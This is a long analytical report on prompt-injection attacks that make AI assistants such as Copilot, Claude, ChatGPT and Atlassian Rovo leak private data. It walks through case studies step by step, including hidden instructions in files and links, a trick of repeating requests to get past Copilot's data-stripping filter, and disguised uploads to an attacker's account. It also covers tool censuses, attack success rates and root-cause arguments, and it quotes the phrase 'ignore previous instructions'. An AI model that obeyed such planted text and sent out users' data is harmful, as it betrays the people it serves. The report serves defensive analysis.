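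An administrator can turn off Rovo's web search for the whole organization. When PromptArmor did this, the attack still worked, because the setting removed the search but left the tool that opens search results. The setting does prevent planted text from arriving through a web search, but an administrator could easily assume that it also keeps Rovo from contacting outside websites. The Hacker News (2026) found that Atlassian's page about the setting does not mention requests that the assistant composes itself.

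PromptArmor says the demonstration worked because nothing checked whether Rovo had written the address itself. OpenAI's rule on unaltered addresses would have stopped it, even in the form that ZombieAgent defeated. No one else has publicly reproduced the result with web search turned off.

PromptArmor calls the leak zero-click, but The Hacker News doubts that label because the user had to give Rovo the file. The label would fit better if Rovo had found the instructions by itself in a customer's support ticket. PromptArmor names support tickets as another possible source, but its demonstration used the uploaded file.

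Atlassian received the report on 23 May 2026 and assigned it a case number two days later. PromptArmor asked for updates in June and July, heard nothing more and published on 5 August, saying Rovo was still vulnerable. Three days later, The Hacker News could not confirm that Atlassian had fixed the problem.

### RovoBlast and the link that was already a prompt

Varonis reported another Rovo leak in *RovoBlast* (2026), two days after PromptArmor's report. As in SearchLeak, the instructions were in a link to the vendor's own website, and Rovo ran them when a signed-in user clicked the link. The attacker did not need to know the victim's organization, because Atlassian's website filled it in.

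*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, a report to Atlassian that loacker published on Bugcrowd, describes how Rovo could leak private data through an image request. The planted text asked Rovo to help identify a picture whose address had a gap for the data. Rovo filled the gap and requested the picture from the attacker's server. The demonstration leaked an API key from a Confluence page. The same method worked on Jira and on data from connected SharePoint and Outlook accounts.

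Varonis puts more emphasis on ResearchAgent, a part of Rovo that can browse websites in several steps without supervision. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that the record of such a leak would resemble ordinary research. Varonis learned what ResearchAgent could do by asking Rovo, which is weak evidence because a model's description of its own tools can be wrong. The Bugcrowd report is better evidence that data could reach an outside server. It also suggests that Rovo's protections against untrusted prompts are slightly stronger than Varonis's phrase "almost non-existent" implies, since loacker used indirect wording specifically to get past them.

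Atlassian received this report on 4 November 2025, paid a $6,000 reward and fixed the flaw on its servers on 8 July 2026. Links of this kind can no longer make Rovo run a stranger's instructions. The fix covers only such links, and PromptArmor's attack did not need one because its instructions came in a file. Neither Rovo report mentions an attack being used against a real organization.

Varonis warns that customers cannot fully uninstall Rovo. However, according to The Hacker News, administrators can block it for individual Atlassian apps, and some customers on the Enterprise plan can also limit it to particular groups of users. If a site runs several apps from the Jira family, Rovo's search and chat remain available until administrators block Rovo in all of them.

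### A script that kept copying workbooks

In May 2026, PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* demonstrated a leak in which the model only had to start a program. The leak involved an OpenAI extension that puts ChatGPT in a sidebar next to a spreadsheet. People had downloaded the extension more than 185,000 times in less than a month.

In the demonstration, a user working on a company's financial model imports an outside data set. The imported sheet contains instructions in white text. When the user asks ChatGPT to add the data to the model, ChatGPT follows the instructions and runs a script that the attacker controls. The script has the permissions the user gave the extension, and it sends the financial model to the attacker's server. It then looks through the stolen data for links to other spreadsheets, copies those and searches them too. It copies 12 workbooks in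 total.

Once the script started, the attack no longer depended on the model's compliance. Clicking the stop button in the sidebar did not stop the script. OpenAI's rule about addresses probably would not have helped either, because it covers pages that ChatGPT fetches, whereas a separate program sent this data. The script could also cover the sidebar with an imitation that recorded whatever the user typed.

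The extension has a setting that makes ChatGPT ask before it edits a sheet. PromptArmor had turned it on, but ChatGPT still ran the script without asking. Like Rovo's web search setting, this setting covered less than a cautious user might expect. An organization can control who has access to the extension, but PromptArmor found that OpenAI's documentation did not mention that the model could run privileged scripts.

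PromptArmor emailed OpenAI on 8 May and received an automated reply about the proper reporting channel. PromptArmor answered that it preferred email, wrote again on 12 and 18 May, and published on 25 May without having heard from a person. Its choice of channel may partly explain why nobody replied. Seventeen days is short notice compared with the roughly seven weeks OpenAI needed for ShadowLeak, but publishing let companies restrict the extension while its users were still exposed.

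### The part to remove in each case

The table gives the roles in each demonstration and one component whose removal would have stopped it.

| Case | Untrusted input | Private data | Exit | Component to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Stranger's email | Other mail | Deep Research's browsing tool | Browsing tool |
| ZombieAgent, email version | Stranger's email | Other mail | ChatGPT's browsing tool | Browsing tool |
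| Gemini calendar | Invitation | User's other meetings | New event that the attacker can see | Gemini's ability to create events |
| Rovo, uploaded file | Text hidden in the file | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | Tool that opens web addresses | That tool |
| RovoBlast | Prompt in a link | Confluence pages and connected data | Request for an outside image | Automatic running of prompts from links |
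| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Imported sheet | User's workbooks | Attacker's script | ChatGPT's ability to run outside scripts |

Removing ChatGPT's browsing tool would not have stopped every version of ZombieAgent, because Radware also leaked data through images in the user's browser, although less reliably. Rovo displays images too, and PromptArmor considers them a second way for data to leak, but it did not build a complete attack with them.

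The user could have stopped ShadowLeak from sending data out by turning off web access while Deep Research read the mail. Reports that need both mail and the web would then take two conversations. Even so, a user who copied the mail summary into the web conversation could carry over both private data and planted instructions.

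## How common the combination is, and whether attackers have used it

Only the companies that run assistants can see which tools each user has connected, so outside researchers have instead counted the available tools and searched public places for planted instructions.

### A census of 12,230 tools

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term "parasitic toolchain attack" for attacks in which planted text makes an assistant string legitimate tools together. They labelled 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers by whether each could bring in the text, collect private data or send it out, and these labels closely match the three roles.

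The researchers took servers from three public lists and kept those that were easy to install. A language model proposed labels from each tool's description and inputs, and three people checked them. At this stage, 5,666 tools appeared to fill a role. The researchers then ran the tools in Cursor, using fake secrets where they could, and kept a label only if the tool behaved as labeled. That left 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%).

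| Role | Tools | Servers with such a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | 487 | 128 |
| Private data | 406 | 155 |
| Exit | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The count of two servers with all three roles is probably too low. In their attack tests, Zhao and colleagues used a Gmail server to read planted mail in one case and to send out stolen data in another. A mailbox is also private, so that server fills all three roles by the definitions used here. The census may have missed others because about 30% of the servers needed accounts or tokens that the researchers could not easily get, and some would not run at all.

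The census also seems to undercount exits. Only six of the 487 tools that bring in outside text were also labelled as exits, although a tool that can fetch any web address can send data in that address, as in ShadowLeak. Search tools can also send data out. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes ChatGPT connectors that were allowed only "search" and "fetch". A search query can carry data from one source to the server behind another, and planted text can make the model write such a query.

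### Possible combinations and actual installations

Choosing one tool for each role from the census gives about 37.6 million combinations (487 × 406 × 190). This count does not measure how many people have connected any of them.

Not every combination leaks data. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools and tried each ten times in Cursor, which was set to run tools without user approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs did. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections, which the researchers thought were too unrelated for a model to use together naturally.

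The choice of model mattered even more. In a further test with one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in more than 70% of runs. Users who approve each call by hand would have some extra protection, but the researchers cite Anthropic's figures that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones approve everything automatically.

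Larger studies followed in 2026, but they measured other things. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 MCP tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something grew from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. These categories do not match the three roles. A tool that edits a file on the user's own computer changes something without sending data anywhere, and a tool that reads data may read a stranger's web page or the user's mail. Stein could not observe whether people used the tools they downloaded.

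Some listed servers are not running. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that of the 464 live MCP servers it confirmed on the internet in July 2026, 193 were gone three days later. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) also found listed servers that returned only errors or did not respond.

ChatGPT users can easily combine apps, because several can share one conversation. According to *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), the app catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026. The number of possible pairs rose from 7,381 to 393,828, about 53 times as many. OpenAI reviews each app before publishing it, but reviewing every pair would be a far larger job.

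*MCPHunt* (2026) tested what models do when several servers are connected. Five models moved data in ways the benchmark's policy forbade, at rates from 11.5% to 41.3%. These rates come from prepared tasks, so they do not estimate how often data leaks in ordinary use.

### Connectors that change after approval

PromptArmor tracked 2,517 Claude and ChatGPT connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 of them, or 37%, had changed (*Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*). A Russian news report based on this study, Antipov's *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (July 2026), claimed that a third of the connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks.

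That figure covers any change, including a new tool or a rewritten description. Connectors requested only 86 new permission scopes (rights that a user grants, such as editing files). At most 3.4% of the sample could have made those requests, and the true share is lower because the finance service Brex accounted for 16 of them. Another 21 connectors, less than 1%, went from read-only to being able to create, edit or delete content. The headline therefore overstated the share that changed permissions, probably by a factor of ten or more.

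The sample is also slightly unclear. PromptArmor describes the connectors as already live, but it counted 1,442 connectors in the two catalogues in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. Some of the 2,517 connectors probably appeared during the study and had less time to change. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it benefits if customers find the changes alarming.

Even a small share of such changes matters, because one new tool can complete the combination. Suppose an administrator approves a connector that reads mail but cannot send it, in an assistant with no web access and a plain-text chat window. The connector supplies untrusted input and private data, but the assistant has no way to send data out. If the connector's maker later adds a tool for sending mail, the assistant has all three roles, even though the administrator's check was correct at the time and nobody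 in the company has changed a setting since.

A set of tools therefore has to be checked again as it grows. The connector's maker cannot do this for its customers because it does not know what else each customer has connected.

Existing connectors gained 1,686 new tools during the study. Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32, including ones for creating channels and inviting people. Changes to instructions can matter too. ChatGPT added a field that lets connectors put instructions directly into the model's context window, and 283 connectors were using it by the end of June. One of them, Aleph, instructed the model to send feedback whenever a tool gave poor results. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain sensitive data from the user's work. Aleph would receive that data even without an attacker.

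Data may also reach more companies than a reviewer expects. Antipov reports that, of the 487 Claude connectors PromptArmor examined, 189 could pass requests to other AI providers.

The official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, has a similar problem. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in August 2026. About half had changed their description, software packages or web address, and 40.6% had made a change that left every identifier the same, most often by rewriting a description. The paper also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

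The registry does not record tool definitions, so an administrator could not use it to find out that a server had gained a sending tool. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review on the day of installation could be out of date the same day.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Researchers can search the public web for text that attackers have planted there. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. After checking the matches, they found 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages.

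Only 13 of these instructions aimed to steal data. Nine asked a model to reveal its maker's instructions, and four asked for secrets. Far more tried to make a model produce nonsense, stop it from reusing the page's content, or expose it as a bot. In many cases, the site's owner was defending the site against automated readers.

In 5,200 trials, 13 models were asked to summarize a page that contained planted instructions. The instructions worked at most 8% of the time, mainly on smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure preserved, the instructions worked 0.2% to 1.1% of the time. Because the task was to summarize a page, these trials do not measure how often a model with tools would leak data.

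Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It searched monthly archives of two to three billion web pages for known phrases, then had Gemini and then people check the matches. It found a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It did not find significant numbers of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious instructions of all kinds increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the starting number.

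Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint also found planted instructions, and it lists stealing API keys among the malicious purposes.

These searches are fairly good evidence that data-stealing instructions were rare on ordinary public web pages up to early 2026. They are much weaker evidence about the attacks in the earlier sections, because web archives do not contain private mail, calendar invitations or support tickets. Google's archive also left out most social media. A search for typical phrases would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which was worded to look like an ordinary business request.

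### Attempts and confirmed losses

A planted instruction counts as an attempted attack on a product only when someone directs it at an assistant that people use, for example by emailing it to an employee. Confirming a loss requires more evidence, such as a record that the assistant sent private data and the attacker received it.

The leaks described so far were all demonstrations, and Slack, Microsoft and Supabase each said they knew of no affected customers. But thefts may well have occurred elsewhere. Stein writes that criminals have manipulated AI agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. He cites other reports for this, and does not specify which cases were leaks and which were transfers, or whether the criminals planted the instructions or typed them directly. His account gives reason to think the danger is more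 than theoretical, but not enough detail to tell how many of these cases involved the three-part combination.

Incident databases do not give a reliable count of thefts either. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes Invariant Labs' account of its own GitHub demonstration, which someone counting entries without reading them could easily mistake for a theft.

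The OECD's monitor distinguishes incidents from hazards, but not consistently. Its entry *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* classifies the Slack leak as a hazard, a plausible future harm, because nobody had documented any damage before the patch. Yet the monitor labelled CamoLeak an incident, although it was also only a demonstration. An AI system wrote the explanation for the Slack label, which may be one reason for the inconsistency.

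### How much an absence of reports would prove

Suppose that no theft of this kind had ever become public. If each theft had a probability *d* of being discovered and reported, independently of the others, the probability that *n* thefts produced no report would be

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If the chance that a theft is noticed and reported, *d*, is 10%, then 29 thefts would all go unreported only about 5% of the time, so a lack of reports would be good evidence against a larger number. With *d* at 1%, it would take about 300 thefts to reach the same 5%, so a lack of reports is less reassuring when thefts are harder to notice and report.

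There are good reasons to think *d* is low. Both the user and the employer's monitoring software can miss a leak through an everyday function, such as displaying an image or opening a web page. A company that learns a stranger has its API key may have no reason to suspect the assistant. Even a company that does suspect it may prefer not to tell anyone.

Vendors can look for attacks more easily than outsiders can. OpenAI can check which web addresses its servers have fetched, and Microsoft can count the planted instructions its mail scanner detects. But a vendor can find only what its records still contain, and it has a commercial reason to avoid looking too hard or to describe the results favourably. If a vendor says it has found no evidence of theft, that is more informative if it also says which records it searched and how far back they went.

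Most of the disclosures come from security firms, many of which sell protection against the attacks they describe. A firm gains more attention from a leak in ChatGPT or Copilot than from one in a little-known product, and more from one successful attack than from many failed ones. This affects which cases become public, so the published cases can't be used to estimate what share of assistants is vulnerable.

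The lack of published cases is some evidence that such thefts are not very common, because firms that sell protection would benefit greatly from publishing a confirmed one. Several of these firms monitor their customers' systems, so if thefts were very common, one of them would probably have found a case it could publish, although confidentiality agreements might prevent it from naming the victim.

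Attackers may also have had easier ways to steal data. Google notes that people used to consider these attacks exotic and difficult, and that even when an attack succeeded, assistants often failed to carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated as assistants become more capable and attackers automate their work.

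## Whether the combination or something else was the root cause

If attacks do become more frequent and sophisticated, as Google expects, the makers of assistants will have to decide what to change first. The argument for changing the combination of roles has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each component is acceptable on its own.
2. A leak needs untrusted input, private data and an exit in one assistant.
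3. Nobody can rely on a model to ignore planted instructions.
4. Therefore, designers must change the combination.

The first premise matters because a designer could remove a component that was unacceptable on its own. The mailbox reader and the calendar writer in the earlier example are each acceptable on their own. GitHub's MCP server, which fills all three roles, is not, although its individual functions are.

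The second premise is partly true by definition, since every leak involves private data and an exit. But a leak can happen without untrusted input, as when an assistant emailed salary figures to a distribution list with no attacker involved. The premise therefore holds only for leaks caused by planted text. Evidence can show what fills each role, and whether anyone has to connect extra tools to fill them all.

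The third premise does most of the work. If models reliably ignored planted instructions, a designer could leave every tool connected.

If all three premises are true, removing a role would stop these leaks, but other changes might stop them too, so the conclusion does not quite follow. Like the house fire in Mackie's example, a leak has several necessary parts, and people have proposed at least three besides the combination as the root cause.

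### Three rival explanations

One alternative explanation is that the model fails to separate instructions from data. The Hacker News gave this as the root cause of Reprompt, an attack on the personal version of Microsoft's Copilot. The best argument for it is that the same weakness also causes harm without a leak, for example when a stranger's email makes an assistant fill a calendar with false appointments. Blocking the ways data can leave would not prevent that. On this view, a model that reliably separated instructions from data would end the leaks even with every tool still connected.

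Another rival explanation is that the assistants had more access than their tasks needed. Claude did not need access to private repositories to read the issues in a game's public repository, and Cursor did not need access to every table in the database to show one support ticket. GitHub and Postgres enforce access rights regardless of what the model does, so narrow rights protect data even when an attacker has fooled the model. If this explanation is correct, the leaks should stop once an assistant can reach only what its current task requires.

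The last competing explanation is that ordinary software faults caused the leaks. In EchoLeak, Copilot's filter missed one way of writing a link. According to an account of SearchLeak published by the Cloud Security Alliance, three separate weaknesses each enabled the next, and such attacks build on older weaknesses. Microsoft stopped both attacks by repairing Copilot, without removing its access to mail or files. If faults are the root cause, leaks from a product should become rarer as its maker repairs the faults, and eventually stop.

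| Explanation | Repair that should end the leaks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of roles | Remove a role, or block the path between roles | A leak by planted text from an assistant that lacks one of the roles |
| No separation of instructions and data | A model that reliably ignores planted text | A leak in which the model only did what its user appeared to ask |
| Access wider than the task needs | Access limited to the current task | A leak of data that the task required |
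| Software faults | Repair of each fault | A leak without a fault, or new leaks after each repair |

### How often current models follow planted text

Models have become much harder to fool. In November 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, according to the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) that Anthropic published in July 2026. The two benchmarks differ, so these figures don't measure the size of the improvement, but Opus 5 also did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the newer benchmark.

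The newer benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Anthropic selected the attacks and ran the comparison, so it could have favoured its own model. However, it tested Claude without additional safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some.

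Gray Swan has since published its own figures. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, did worst at 94.3%. A company that builds an assistant on a freely available model may therefore get far less protection than the best results suggest.

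PromptArmor has also attacked leading models in simulated office work and reports successes against every provider. Its *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5%.

Gray Swan also held a large public competition with government institutes and AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results.

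The contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. But in most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model's answer also hid what had happened. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, whether or not they hid it. That range is more relevant to a leak, because the data is gone even if the user finds out right away.

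OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company trained a model to invent attacks because its latest models had become too good for the usual tests to distinguish between them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests had a success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two other versions, Terra and Luna. The order was reversed in Anthropic's comparison, where Luna did worst, with a success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts. Success rates therefore depend on the test as well as the model. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports an OpenAI figure for the newer GPT-6 Sol equivalent to a success rate of 2.87%.

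Results also vary with the kind of work. The table shows Anthropic's test results for Opus 5 in extended thinking mode against attackers who had refined their methods.

| Kind of work | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success when safeguards were on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
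| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The browser result is the best evidence against the third premise. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes it as a sign that the problem may be solved in browsers. However, the model had help from two safeguards in reaching zero successful attacks. One inspected incoming text for planted instructions, and the other blocked dangerous tool calls. The second safeguard limits what a fooled model can do, so the result partly supports that approach.

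A record of zero successful attacks may also not last. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test in February 2026. Five months later, Anthropic's card showed the newer Opus 4.8 failing in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The tests were probably different, and a perfect score applies only to the attacks the testers tried.

### Why a low rate can add up

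Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With the 4.7% measured for Opus 4.5, ten attempts should give

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%,

and 100 attempts should give about 99%. The benchmark's actual results were 33.6% and 63%. The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, because the attempts were not independent. If ten attempts have failed, the target is probably one of the harder ones, so the eleventh is less likely to succeed than the first was.

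Opus 5's results show the same thing more clearly. If each attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 67% of coding scenarios, or 27 of the 40. Attackers succeeded in 13. In the computer test, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The other 13 scenarios had no successes. When some targets are weaker than others, putting the average rate into the formula overstates how many targets will fail.

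Attempts can also resemble one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study of two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but a small model trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for a model trained on the smaller one. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. If so, thousands of failed attempts may also be variations on a few ideas, which would make them weak evidence that a new kind of attack would fail.

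Willison (2026) made a similar point in June. He thought that training had made attacks much harder, but that 6,000 failed attempts did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. He still advised against using such systems where an attack could do irreversible damage. A leak does irreversible damage because the exposed data can't be taken back.

The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, even if the attempts are not independent. If an attacker sends a planted email to 10,000 people whose assistants read it, and the success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of successes is 20. The real rate could be much lower, because most attackers know less about their targets than testers do. Anthropic also notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can prepare on a private account first, as Radware did for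 ShadowLeak.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader replied that the paper Schneier cited does not prove that prevention is impossible. The third premise requires only that current models fail too often for the data at stake, not that prevention is impossible. This is true for a mailbox containing password-reset codes, but may no longer be true for a list of lunch appointments.

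### Reprompt: a link that gave Copilot its instructions

Leaks from assistants with nothing connected to them seem to be a problem for the second premise. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a leak that needed no plugins or connectors.

As in SearchLeak, the attacker sends a link to Microsoft's website with a prompt written into the address, and Copilot runs the prompt when a signed-in user clicks the link. In the demonstration, the prompt was disguised as a puzzle about a picture. To solve it, Copilot had to put the user's name into an address on the attacker's server and open that address.

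Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually opened an address only if it had a reason to, and the puzzle gave it one. It could also remove sensitive data from an address before opening it, but it did this only for the first request, so Varonis instructed it to make every request twice. In a test with a secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request and sent it in the second.

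The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions. In Varonis's example, it requested the user's local time, then their location, then any other information Copilot had about them, and finally a summary of their last conversation. The exchange continued even if the user closed the page. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker later took.

Microsoft had repaired the flaw by the time Varonis published its report in January 2026. The version of Copilot for businesses was not affected.

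### Claudy Day: Anthropic's own file service as the exit

Elad Luz of the firm Oasis Security found a leak in Claude that also needed no added tools. He named it Claudy Day, though it appears as "Cloudy Day" in TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*. Luz (2026), in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, explains how it worked:

1. The attacker buys a Google advertisement that displays the address claude.com. A page on that site forwarded visitors to any address, so the advertisement can lead to a link the attacker wrote.
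2. The link opens a new chat in Claude with a request already in the text box. The user sees a harmless request, but the box also contains instructions inside HTML tags, which it does not display.
3. The user presses Enter, and Claude receives both.
4. Claude searches the user's earlier conversations for a sensitive one, such as a conversation about health, and writes it to a file.
5. Claude uploads the file to Anthropic's file service, using an access key that belongs to the attacker.
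6. The attacker finds the file in their own Anthropic account and asks Claude to read it out.

Several restrictions held, leaving the file service as the remaining way to send the data out. The environment where Claude runs code could contact only a short list of servers, so it could not send the file directly to the attacker. Claude's tool for opening web pages was not available at the start of a conversation, and Claude refused to open suspicious addresses. Luz also considered sending the data to Anthropic as a prompt under the attacker's key, but account holders cannot read those prompts afterwards.

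The hidden text also had to persuade Claude to make the upload, so it presented the upload as a programming lesson with a dummy key that was expected to fail. The whole text became visible in the chat after the user pressed Enter, so an attentive user would have noticed it, though possibly too late.

PromptArmor had already used an upload to an attacker's Anthropic account in its attack on Claude Cowork. Anthropic fixed the hidden-text problem in Claudy Day before Luz published his findings in March 2026. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a summary updated on 27 May, still describes the fixes for the other two problems as unfinished. Oasis Security later reported an attack that used the same file service, but with instructions that arrived through a link that opened Claude's desktop app and ran the attacker's prompt without showing it to the user. Fixing the hidden-text problem had not stopped the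 leak, because Claude could still upload data to an attacker's account.

### CoSnitch: with and without connected accounts

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) returns to the personal version of Copilot. The researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt by itself. Its answer included an undocumented setting that could be added to the link. Normally the link only filled in the text box and the user had to press Enter, but with this setting the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded.

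As in Reprompt, the data in CoSnitch left through Copilot's built-in function for opening web pages. The attack worked without integrations, but connected services increased what it could leak. Without them, the attacker could obtain only what the user had shared with Copilot, according to TechRadar. If the user had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, Copilot could search those too, and in one test it retrieved an email that contained a password.

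Varonis points out that the attack exploited no flaw in Gmail or in the system that lets users grant access to it. Copilot read the mail with the user's permission. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Varonis found no sign that attackers had exploited it. The Claudy Day and Reprompt reports also describe demonstrations, and neither mentions a victim.

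### Whether these cases refute the second premise

Someone who thinks of the combination as a set of products that a user has connected must accept that these cases refute the premise. Nobody had combined anything in Reprompt or Claudy Day. But all three roles were present:

| Attack | Untrusted input | Private data | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Prompt in a link, then replies from the attacker's server | Name, location, memory and conversations | Copilot's function for opening web pages |
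| Claudy Day | Hidden text in a pre-filled request | Earlier conversations | Upload to Anthropic's file service |
| CoSnitch | Prompt in a link | Conversations and memory, plus any connected accounts | Copilot's function for opening web pages |

Each assistant's maker had supplied the combination, so the premise that combining tools caused the leaks still holds if built-in functions count as tools. They should, because data moves through them in the same way. Samoilenko had already demonstrated this in 2023 with an attack on ChatGPT in which data left through the chat window.

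Defending the premise this way is risky. If an investigator can always assign some function to each role after a leak, the premise can explain every leak without predicting any. It is useful only if a designer applies it beforehand, by listing everything that brings in text, holds private data or contacts another server. Such a list for Claude would have included a file service that accepts anyone's key only if the person writing it had thought to ask who could read an upload. Luz found this way to send data out by reading Anthropic's developer documentation.

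These cases weaken the first premise, that each component was acceptable alone. Memory, web access and pre-filled requests are each reasonable features, but a page that forwards visitors to any address and a text box that hides part of what it will send are both well-known kinds of flaws, even on their own.

### Where the explanations conflict

The link attacks are evidence against blaming the model alone. In Reprompt and CoSnitch, the application presented a stranger's text to the model as the user's own request, so even a model that obeyed only its user would have followed it. The Hacker News blames the assistant as a whole, which is consistent with these attacks, but part of the fix then belongs in ordinary software, which has to record that the text came from a link. A model can still help by refusing a request that looks dangerous, as Claude did until Luz disguised the upload.

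Wide access explains Claudy Day well, because Claude did not need an old conversation about health to answer a harmless request. But even access limited to the user's task would not have prevented the ShadowLeak theft. The user had asked Deep Research to look through the day's mail for information about a new employee, and the leak consisted of an employee's name and address. After CoSnitch, Varonis advised users, among other things, to connect fewer accounts. It says this reduces the damage, which is more accurate than saying it would end the leaks.

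The software explanation is right about how most of these attacks succeeded, and repairs stopped the published versions, but its prediction about later leaks has held up poorly. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got data out of the business version of Copilot through approved Microsoft domains. The personal version remained vulnerable to CoSnitch for seven months after Microsoft patched Reprompt, even though both attacks sent data out by the same route. The GitHub demonstration didn't need a fault in the server's code.

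A defender of the software explanation could reasonably reply that Microsoft and Anthropic repaired the wrong fault, and should have stopped the assistant from sending private data to servers that a stranger can read. That fix also follows from the combination explanation, as does narrower access. A token that excludes private repositories removes private data from the combination, and a filter that recognizes every form of image removes one way for data to leave. In these cases, the explanations describe different necessary parts of one cause, and a company can act on several together. The dispute over GitHub tokens was largely of this kind.

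The disagreement about models leads to different designs. Someone who blames the model can leave all three roles in place and wait for the attacks' success rate to fall, while someone who blames the combination has to give up some useful function now. The measured rates support the first position more than they did a year ago, at least for the best models with safeguards switched on. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless concluded from their competition that training is not enough. The 44 attacks in their collection that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, which suggests that the models share a weakness. Their paper recommends designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

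## Designs that keep untrusted text away from private data and exits

Dziemian and colleagues' recommendation assumes that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so the designer has to stop even a fooled model from sending private data to a stranger. The poor record of other defences supports this approach. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences that relied on special prompts, extra training, filters and similar methods. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that attackers who could keep adjusting their text beat most of these defences more than 90% of the time. The majority were first reported to have attack success rates near zero.

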